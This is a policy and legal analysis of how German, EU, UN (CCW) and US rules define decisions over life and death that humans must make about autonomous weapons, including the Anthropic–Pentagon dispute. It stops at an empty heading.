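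The court rejected several arguments for shooting down a plane with passengers aboard. It held that boarding a plane does not mean consenting to be shot down. A life has the same protection however short it will be, so the state may not kill the passengers on the ground that they will die anyway. Anyone who treats them as part of the weapon denies that they are human beings. The state also could not rely on its duty to protect the people below, because it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

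The judges also doubted that anyone could know enough to give the order. Fighter pilots can see little of what is happening on board, messages between cabin, cockpit and ground get garbled, and the situation can change within seconds. The minister would usually have to act on suspicion.

The court reached a different view on aircraft with nobody aboard, or only the attackers. Shooting down attackers does not violate their dignity, because the state holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do. They can also save themselves at any time by turning away or landing. The state may therefore kill them if this is proportionate, which also means considering where the debris will fall. (The law was void even for these cases, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.)

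This ruling limits which killings the state may authorise and does not address whether a human has to order them. The court struck down the law even though it gave the decision to a human. The ruling also concerns the use of the armed forces outside war, so it does not determine whether a drone may attack enemy infantry.

The court reasoned that killing attackers is compatible with their dignity partly because they can prevent it by turning back. That is only true if someone or something detects that they have turned back, which a sentry gun that cannot tell a retreating man from an advancing one would fail to do. This gives German lawyers a more exact objection than the general complaint that machines dehumanise their victims. But it applies only to guns that cannot recognise retreat or surrender, so a better machine could avoid it. Even in Germany, anyone who wants to reserve the decision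 for humans permanently must also argue that being killed by a machine turns a person into an object however well the machine works.

### Lives abroad and the Ramstein ruling

A second ruling concerns people outside Germany. The United States uses a satellite relay station at its Ramstein air base in western Germany to steer armed drones. It told the German defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany had no objections. In August 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of several men. In 2014 the men sued Germany to make it stop the use of the base for such strikes.

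Frau and Brunner recount how the courts disagreed. The first court dismissed the claim. In 2019 an appeal court ordered the government to make sure that drone operations in Yemen through Ramstein complied with international law, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020. On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court also ruled against the men, but it accepted that Article 2(2) can oblige Germany to protect foreigners abroad from another state.

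This duty arises only if German public authority has a sufficient connection to the danger, through a specific contribution of some weight, and there is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules of international law that protect life. The court gives considerable weight to the German government's legal view on this, as long as that view is defensible. DW's *US drone war* (2025) was headlined "Berlin not absolved of all responsibility". But Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without Limits*, which discusses a later arms export case that tested the same criteria, criticizes how much freedom the court leaves the government.

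The second condition could matter for software. If the Bundeswehr gives an ally a program that cannot recognise surrender, every drone running it will have the same flaw, which looks more like a systematic violation than one pilot's mistake would. Whether supplying the program is a significant enough contribution would depend on the circumstances.

The Ramstein ruling affects whose lives a definition of critical decisions should cover. A German decision to share target data or software can be critical even if it endangers only foreigners thousands of kilometres away and another country's forces do the shooting. Like the 2006 judgment, the ruling does not determine who or what must decide.

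### Levels of criticality and the EU's military exclusion

A third possible source is the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel that reported to the German government in 2019. Clifford Chance's *Report by the German Data Ethics Commission on data handling* (2019) summarises its proposal to regulate algorithms using a pyramid of five levels of criticality, based on how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Systems on the first level have almost no potential for harm and need no special rules. For the levels above, the commission recommended transparency duties, then approval before use, then continuous supervision. On the fifth level, where the potential for harm is untenable, it recommended that the state ban the system in whole or in part.

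BMVg cites the commission's report in a footnote about bias but does not use its levels. They would have helped because they combine the severity of harm with its probability. The interest test must do the same, or it would cover every brake check. The levels would need to be adapted for military use, though, because the commission was thinking mainly of civilian software, and a weapon designed to kill would rank near the top of its pyramid however carefully an army used it. They would also need to be applied to individual decisions, since those are what the rule covers, and the commission graded only whole systems.

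The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, also sorts systems by risk and requires human oversight of the high-risk ones. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Recital 24 of its preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for AI connected with lethal force.

In a legal opinion attached to K-9000/102, the ministry concludes that the exclusion depends on what a system is for, not who uses it. Exercises and measures to keep troops ready for operations count as military, but flood relief does not, even when soldiers provide it. Merely claiming that a system is military is not enough to exclude it. The ministry has reason to want a broad exclusion, because the Act's disclosure duties could reveal secrets and its paperwork could slow procurement. It promises that any system it uses under the exclusion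 will still meet legal and ethical standards, but for weapons those standards depend on the undefined term "critical decisions".

### The interest test applied to three systems

German law protects life and physical integrity together, so the interest test is a natural way to fill the gap, though it works better for some systems than for others.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives. If a platoon launches one over a city and its software finds an armoured vehicle parked beside a block of flats, an attack will probably kill the vehicle's crew and may kill some residents. The decision to attack is therefore critical under any sensible threshold. The drone can usually keep circling while a soldier looks at the picture, so requiring approval is only a small disadvantage unless the link fails. The ministry would presumably agree, because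 the target is in a city. The two approaches differ when the same drone finds a crewed patrol boat far out at sea. The attack is still critical under the interest test, but the ministry might accept it without human approval.

The second system calculates a fitness-for-duty score from soldiers' medical records, sleep and heart rate. Suppose it assesses 1,000 soldiers before a hard summer march, and 50 of them have an undiagnosed heart condition. It flags 45 of these and 95 healthy soldiers, and clears the other 860, including five with the condition. If each of those five has a 2 per cent chance of dying on the march, a cleared soldier's average risk is about one in 8,600. As with the ambulance routes, which carried a similar risk, a human should decide whether to use the program and how many missed cases are acceptable, but does not need to confirm each clearance.

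The program mainly threatens the careers of the 140 soldiers it flags. A healthy sergeant who misses a deployment because of a low score has suffered no physical harm, so she has no right to a human decision under the interest test. Yet the ministry singles out this kind of system in its footnote. She has more protection under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ministry accepts that the regulation applies to the Bundeswehr but wants to make consistent use of exceptions for military purposes. The sergeant may therefore have a stronger claim to human judgement about her score than an enemy soldier has when a weapon selects him, which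 again suggests that the footnote and the weapons rules serve different purposes.

The third system, a logistics planner, shows why grading a whole program does not work. Most of its decisions concern supplies such as boots and printer paper. But suppose it has to send a convoy of artillery shells by one of two roads. The short road carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would kill two soldiers on average. The long road reduces that chance to 0.1 per cent but adds three hours to the journey. Over 100 convoys, about four soldiers would die on the short road and 0.2 on the long road. However, the delay might cause more deaths than the long road prevents if a battery runs out of shells while it is protecting troops under attack.

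An officer should decide how much danger to the drivers is acceptable for a faster delivery. She could set a limit in advance and have the planner refer a case to her whenever the predicted risk exceeds it or a hospital would run short of blood. Deliveries of boots and paper could then go ahead without her.

### Sauer's proposal and the risks of not using AI

Around 2022, the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* that Germany should stop waiting for agreement in Geneva and write its own rules. He proposed that the Bundeswehr be required to keep meaningful human control over its weapons and renounce any weapon whose design or use makes that impossible. It should also renounce weapons aimed exclusively at people, such as those whose target profiles consist of faces, body heat or gait.

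Sauer regards delegating life-and-death decisions to algorithms as a violation of dignity, except in self-defence. For example, a frigate on the high seas may automatically shoot down hypersonic missiles, but when infantry use a loitering munition in a town, a human must select and attack the target. Sauer also has a practical concern that the software could confuse the soldiers with the enemy and put them in danger.

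The self-defence exception needs limits. The American crew that shot down the Tornado also believed it was defending itself, and a sentry gun defends a base. Sauer's rule against weapons aimed only at people excludes the sentry gun. To exclude cases like the Tornado, the exception would have to cover only incoming munitions in clear airspace.

K-9000/102 partly resembles this proposal. The ministry draws much the same contrast between the sea and the city, and it also holds that humans can be in control without constantly intervening. But it defines lethal autonomous weapons by their lethality and their ability to decide and learn, the kind of criteria Sauer had already dismissed as unusable in regulatory practice. He expects almost any weapon to be able to operate autonomously at the press of a button, so he considers it more useful to ask whether a human or a machine does each task, when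 and where. His rule would cover a sentry gun in automatic mode, which the ministry's definition does not cover.

Sauer also thought his rules would bring no military disadvantage, because the Bundeswehr would not consider using autonomous weapons against people anyway. That claim is harder to defend after several years of drone war in Ukraine. When infantry attack on foot and on motorcycles and an army's links are jammed, the army is at some disadvantage if its drones may not search for people. The rule may still be right, but its defenders should acknowledge this disadvantage.

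The ministry's risk managers must consider the risks of not using AI as well as those of using it. The ministry argues that the Bundeswehr could fall behind its enemies or lose capabilities as personnel become scarcer, and that people sometimes make more mistakes and react more slowly than machines. It therefore treats bans as a last resort. This is clearly right for a ship with 22 seconds to respond or a wounded soldier whom no medic can reach. But the ministry applies the same reasoning to slow office procedures, and saving staff time does not justify letting a machine put someone's life at risk.

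The Basic Law also limits what can go into that balance. Article 2(2) allows risks to life on both sides to be weighed, but the Constitutional Court held in 2006 that even saving people on the ground could not justify violating the dignity of an aircraft's passengers. A military disadvantage can therefore be weighed only if killing by machine does not violate the victim's dignity. The Court has not decided whether it does.

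The ministry also wants ethical reflection on AI to take account of "normative changes of preference" in crises and conflicts. That phrase may only mean that people accept more risk in a war. But as long as "critical decisions" is undefined, the ministry could let machines make more decisions in wartime without changing its rule.

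## The Geneva talks on the critical functions of autonomous weapons

Germany's defence ministry left "critical decisions" undefined. Diplomats in Geneva have worked for more than ten years on the related question of which weapon functions need special rules when a machine performs them. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2016 its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block any sentence.

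On 4 September 2026 all 128 member states agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and on some conditions for their use, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. The text is not binding, and governments already disagree about what it means.

### Where the term came from

The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" at an expert meeting in March 2014. It wanted to separate autonomy in the steps that lead directly to force from the autonomy of self-steering missiles and aircraft on autopilot, which armies already had and hardly anyone objected to. The four steps it listed were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. By its next expert meeting, in 2016, it had cut the list to selecting and attacking, but it explained that selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

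States later disagreed about whether to list identification separately. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. He also wrote two papers on critical functions in 2025. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, lists both in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. One, a background paper, discussed these functions together with human control. He issued the other on 5 September, the last day of a session. Delegates spent that day on new wording from the ICRC about critical functions, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By January 2026 the chair had put "identify" back into the definition, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

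Adding "identify" can narrow the definition, because the rules then cover only weapons that perform three functions instead of two. The sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area clearly selects and engages its targets ("engage" is the military word for attack). But its maker could argue that it does not identify them, since it only registers movement and cannot tell a soldier from an animal. This argument is stronger for cruder sensors, so the added word might exempt the weapons least able to spare civilians. The counterargument is that identifying a target only means matching a sensor reading to a profile, and that movement is a profile too. That reading seems more sensible, but a government that wanted to keep the gun could choose the other one.

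Adding "identify" to a rule about what humans must control has the opposite effect, because it gives them another step to supervise. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the word both in its definition and in such a rule. It defines the weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, and it also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations that arise from all three functions.

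An army might try to avoid the definition by splitting the work between machines. A reconnaissance drone could identify vehicles and pass a list to an attack drone, which would only select and engage. The December draft addresses this by defining the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so the two drones would count as one system.

### Capability and the "specific group of targets"

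A few hours before the group adopted its text, in den Bosch read his understanding of the definition into the record. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so the test is what a system can do, not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. He added that the group had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them. Germany's own definition is based on purpose and covers only weapons meant primarily to use lethal force against persons. Germany nevertheless joined the consensus and called the result excellent.

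If capability determines whether a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a Phalanx gun probably qualifies even on a ship whose crew always keeps it in manual mode. The Korean sentry gun is harder to classify because the army may have received it without an automatic mode. If the manufacturer could add that mode with a software update, one can say that the gun is already capable of firing by itself, or that it will be capable only after the update. The chair did not address this question.

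The chair did explain an exception for a "specific group of targets". Suppose an officer finds twelve tanks in a wood on a satellite picture and sends a drone to destroy them. The drone chooses which tank to hit, but she has determined the group herself, so on the chair's reading the weapon would seem to fall outside the definition. If she orders the drone to destroy any tank it finds in the valley, she has named only a class of targets, and the weapon falls within the definition. A drone that can hunt any tank presumably meets the definition whichever order she gives, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do. The exception would then cover only weapons that can do no more than attack a group they have been given.

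The exception could still apply to people, because the chair's example of a specific group, "a particular formation", could mean a platoon of 40 soldiers as well as a dozen tanks. A drone built to pursue the members of one platoon might therefore fall outside the definition, although it would select which of them to kill and perhaps determine whether a man lying in a ditch was still fighting.

It is also uncertain how much the chair's explanation will count. Colombia asked for it to be part of the basis for future work, which suggests that not everyone already accepted it. The definition leaves room for later changes, including, in the December version, the exclusion of whole types of system.

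### Death, injury and damage to objects

The December draft has a separate clause to keep the word "lethal" from excluding weapons that don't kill. Excluding them would be odd in the CCW, because its protocol on blinding lasers bans a weapon that leaves its victims alive. Under the clause, a weapon still counts if people can use it without causing loss of life, for example to injure someone or destroy an object. According to Acheson, the chair had changed "death" to "loss of life" in this clause.

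Read strictly, the December clause covers a weapon that can be used without killing, which is not quite the same as a weapon that can only injure. A robot that fires rubber bullets might have been a borderline case. The chair's September explanation makes such a robot easier to include, because he said that the clause on effects and the main definition belong together and that any system with the described capability counts when it is used.

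The definition covers autonomous weapons that injure people, but only because it does not require harm to a person at all. It applies equally to a weapon that destroys empty lorries and one that blinds soldiers. The states have removed an obstacle to protecting bodily integrity without making that protection a reason for the rules.

### What changed between December and September

| | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
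|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can "identify, select, and engage" without an operator's intervention | Based on capability, with an exception for a "specific group of targets" |
| Making, buying and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | No such clause |
| What humans contribute | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", direct or indirect |
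| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | No reference |

The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits their use where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. None of this goes much beyond existing humanitarian law. A sentry gun that predictably shoots everyone who crosses a line may even meet the requirement of anticipated effects, and the legality of using it there would then depend on the ordinary rules of distinction.

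In August the ICRC called the rule on anticipated effects essential. At a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, Brazil complained that the final version did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

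In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because of a dispute over "shall" and "should", and left the matter to later negotiations. He told delegates on 3 September that some of them rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had (UN, transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. A rule that covers only use takes effect only after the army has bought the weapon, when the commander may have no other.

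Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism. It says that Russia, the United States and others weakened provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer refers to design and development, or to ethical considerations. It also omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said that all earlier versions had contained such language, but most of those terms are absent from the December draft and were added by July. Removing them therefore undid an improvement the states had made during 2026, while the cuts on ethics and development left the text weaker than the December draft.

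Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now refers only to humanitarian law and not to international law in general. The chair and Brazil instead described the standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, which might still include human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights applied both bodies of law in the MH17 case. The difference matters for bodily integrity because humanitarian law lets soldiers wound and kill each other, while human rights law requires a state to justify an injury.

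### Human judgement and control

The group had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" since 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces some of the chair's questions to delegates about it. He asked whether the phrase meant accepting that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target. He also asked which features of a situation should determine when and how much human involvement is needed.

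The answer to his question about indirect control seems to be yes. Italy, describing the adopted text, said that human judgement and control is "exercised directly or indirectly". An officer can therefore exercise control by setting the gun's limits at dusk, even if she is asleep when it fires.

The December draft proposes such limits. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations. Users restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Without human intervention, the weapon may not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning while carrying it out. Someone must be able to switch it off in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

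The effect of the limit on the number of attacks depends on the number chosen. If an officer allows the sentry gun one attack, it stops after the first person it shoots, and someone has to decide whether to switch it on again, so in effect a human decides on every further shooting. If she allows it 50 attacks a night, it will probably never reach the limit. The draft gives no number, which may be unavoidable because the same clause has to cover a gun on a fence and a ship under missile attack. The clause alone therefore does not determine whether a human decides about each person.

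In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations thought this wording too weak. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked the group to make sure that "human" applied to both judgement and control, in a statement her organisation published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Yet the United States, Brazil and Singapore used the phrase "control and human judgement" for the adopted text, in which only the judgement is expressly human.

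The word order could matter in a dispute. If a drone turns back at the edge of a permitted area, its software is exercising some control. A lawyer could argue that this control is enough as long as a human judged beforehand that the area was suitable. Human Rights Watch still summarises the text as requiring "human control and judgment", so not everyone who followed the talks closely attaches much weight to the change.

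Delegates also differ on how useful the rest is. Brazil said the final text contained a baseline of practical measures. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying human judgement and control, and France said limits on a weapon changing its own mission were among the points that still need work.

### Türkiye's reading

Before the adoption, Türkiye put its own interpretation on record. It does not think that the references to control and human judgement create any standard beyond existing humanitarian law, or that they require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the text as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within a mission that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye takes the word "must" in the text to apply only to duties that a state already has. This matters because Türkiye never joined Additional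 Protocol I, which contains the fullest rules on precautions and the duty to review new weapons.

Türkiye is probably right that constant human control should not be required. Such a requirement would outlaw the use of Phalanx in automatic mode, and the chair had asked about control exercised in advance. Few supporters of a treaty demand that a person steer a missile all the way to its target.

Türkiye's claim that the text adds no new standard is harder to accept in full. If existing law already requires human judgement, as the ICRC argues, stating this creates no new duty but makes the existing one harder to deny. If existing law does not require it, Türkiye's reading leaves the sentence on human judgement without effect, because a government could break it only by also breaking another rule. Varella reports that the ICRC had wanted the text to go beyond restating the law by clarifying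 it and adding specific measures for these weapons. Pakistan told the same meeting that the safeguards should be judged by whether they were adequate for this century, not by whether their wording already appeared in the law.

### The positions before the Review Conference

The CCW's members meet in a Review Conference every five years, and the one in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were CCW members, but this majority helps little because the CCW decides by consensus. Austria warned that another round of discussion would not settle anything. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

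The United States argued in a 2024 submission that humanitarian law already contains the prohibitions and regulations needed for autonomous weapons, and that states should spell out how to apply them. In September 2026 it praised the new definition and asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law.

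Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. It thinks the weapons have big advantages, even from the standpoint of humanitarian law. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. On that view, two armies could use the same drone and both comply, even if one has an operator approve each attack and the other only has an officer choose the valley where the drone operates.

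China has proposed banning a much narrower set of weapons. Its 2022 working paper distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and lists five characteristics of the former. Such a weapon has enough explosive or other means to kill. No human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of the circumstances and the target. It also learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

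If a weapon must meet all five of China's criteria to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. Adding an off switch would exempt even the worst sentry gun. The learning condition resembles the one in Germany's definition and has the same weakness. Some of the criteria are useful separately, though. A weapon that nobody can stop, or that attacks regardless of the target, is objectionable even if it never learns. China welcomed the September text, which does not follow its five criteria, and asked only that the next mandate be one everyone could accept.

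Singapore regards binding rules as the gold standard, but doubts that a premature treaty would be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. The landmine ban offers some evidence on both sides. Governments concluded it outside the CCW in 1997, and many of them gave up their mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But fear of Russia later led five European countries to leave.

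### A two-year mandate

The Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026, after talks through the night. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), but they did not succeed. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Guardian's account, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported or could accept a protocol, although its army has more reason than most to want autonomous drones.

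The members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The process could end in 2028 with a binding protocol, a political declaration or no agreement.

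Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. It still wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, criticised the mandate as watered down.

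Both assessments are reasonable. Under the earlier mandate, the group only had to formulate elements of an instrument, and it now has to produce the instrument itself. But the governments that blocked a treaty in November can also block one in 2028, and the mandate does not require armies to hold off buying the weapons for the two years until then.

### How well the function test works

An advantage of a test based on functions is that people can apply it to a design before anyone is hurt. An engineer can draw every step between a sensor reading and a shot, and mark the steps that need an operator. A procurement official can check this drawing without estimating how many people will die or taking a position on dignity. To apply the judgement test, she would have to know the circumstances of an attack in advance, such as whether there will be a shepherd's hut beside the truck.

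The Geneva definition, however, classifies weapons by their capability, which Phalanx has even when an operator approves each shot. It does not determine which decisions about a weapon a human must make. These could include buying it, switching it on, choosing the area, approving a kind of target and firing at a particular person. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. A list of functions does not determine how much the operator must know. That depends on the meaning of "control", which the states left partly open.

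The test also misses decision-support systems. According to the officers, Lavender identified possible militants and the army largely adopted its list, but a human approved each attack and a pilot dropped the bomb. Because the Geneva definition joins its three functions with "and", it excludes software that performs only two of them. A treaty built on this definition would not protect the men whose names B. approved in 20 seconds. Replacing "and" with "or" would bring Lavender in, but no army would agree to the change because it would also bring in every camera that can identify a lorry.

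A better fix would attach the human duty to each function separately, whatever system performs it. An officer who attacks a man because software identified him would then have to check the identification herself, with enough time and information to reject it. The December draft came close with its call for a human assessment of identification, selection and engagement, but that clause, too, applies only to weapons that can perform all three.

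A weapon's functions also don't indicate whom it might harm. A drone that hunts unoccupied fuel lorries goes through the same steps as one that hunts infantry, but only the second is likely to kill someone who is surrendering if it makes a mistake. The same sentry gun can also be used at a front line or on a peacetime border. If Human Rights Watch is right that the text now refers only to humanitarian law, it would not protect a teenager climbing the border fence, who has a stronger legal claim not to be shot than a soldier at the front.

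## The United States: case-by-case review and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons individually, before the armed forces develop them and again before fielding them. It does not list attacks that a human must approve. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on a fixed limit of its own, and the government excluded its products from defence contracts.

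### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for missing a chance to clear up such ambiguities. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations.

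Three officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, that it works against an enemy trying to defeat it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change in its software, mission, targets or surroundings requires new approvals, so approval to attack warships would not cover attacking vehicles in a city.

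Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the rest of the directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against objects in a sudden or massed attack, as Phalanx does;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles against objects;
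- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to justify. It does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, and the objects it allows as targets can have people in them. A supervised gun on an uncrewed patrol boat could therefore be exempt from senior review even though it might fire on a motorboat carrying four men to protect the patrol boat. The exemption follows the target test, but firing on the motorboat is plainly a critical decision under the interest test.

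The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The definition agreed in Geneva is based on capability, so it would cover such a drone even though the American review would not. A commander would need specific approval to use the drone's full abilities, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

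In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). This could mean that the armed forces had been cautious or that the exemptions covered every weapon they wanted.

The department did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed rewrite might shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public record of a new version, though the department may have one it has not released.

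The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not define "critical", a word Germany's ministry also uses without defining it. The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That can be true only if "AI" excludes older automatic weapons such as Phalanx.

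### The case for reviewing each weapon

People can exercise judgement before a weapon fires. An engineer does so in deciding what the weapon will treat as a tank, a planner in limiting where and when it can operate, and a commander in switching it on. A rule that requires human judgement at only one of these steps may choose the wrong step. An operator who approves 40 shots an hour may exercise less judgement than a planner who spent two days setting those limits.

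The law of war also binds the people who authorise, direct and operate any weapon. A commander already breaks the law by sending a drone that cannot tell soldiers from farmers into farmland. The main effect of banning the drone is therefore to rule out uses that would have been lawful, and supporters of a ban have to explain what that protects. They can answer that a ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector can find a banned drone in a warehouse before it kills anyone, while a court that tries the commander afterwards has to establish what she knew about the drone and the farmland.

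The strongest argument for case-by-case review is that a ban on a whole kind of weapon may rule out weapons that spare civilians. Suppose a machine-gun crew is firing from the third floor of an occupied block of flats, and jamming keeps piloted drones away. A small drone that recognises the crew by itself might endanger two residents, while shelling the building might endanger 30. If the law bans the use of autonomous weapons against people, the commander cannot legally send the drone, but she can shell the building if she judges that the harm would not be excessive. A reviewer could approve the drone for this task and refuse it for others.

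The argument is sound only if the approval stays narrow. As with sentry guns and target lists, an army that owns thousands of such drones will also attack people it would otherwise have left alone, and those attacks should be compared with no attack rather than with shelling.

Case-by-case review also leaves it unclear in advance what the reviewers will refuse. The directive reserves two decisions for humans, to develop the weapon and to field it, and officials make both long before its sensors detect anyone. They could approve a drone that hunts infantry and still comply with every provision. They must make sure the risk of unintended attacks is reduced to "acceptable levels", but the directive does not define those levels, which leaves officials in the department that wants the weapon to set them.

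### What Anthropic refused

The department began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's contracts had never allowed mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both limits.

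Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the evening before. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed the department's existing uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. The only weapons the company excluded were those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

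Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, writing that it is "incompatible with democratic values" even where current law permits it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He added that without proper oversight they cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". His objections to autonomous weapons would lapse if engineers made the models reliable enough and someone built the guardrails, and he had offered to help with the research. Anthropic therefore did not treat the decision to kill as reserved for humans in the full sense.

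The limit was also narrow. The war with Iran began two days after the statement, and Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. These uses did not violate Anthropic's limit because humans approved the attacks. A function test of this kind allows software to help a few officers work through 1,000 targets in a day, but does not allow it to select even one tank as a target by itself.

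Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The targeting doctrine approved two months later makes it hard to believe that the department had ruled out such weapons. If it had, the two sides disagreed about who decides and hardly at all about the weapons.

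### What the courts decided

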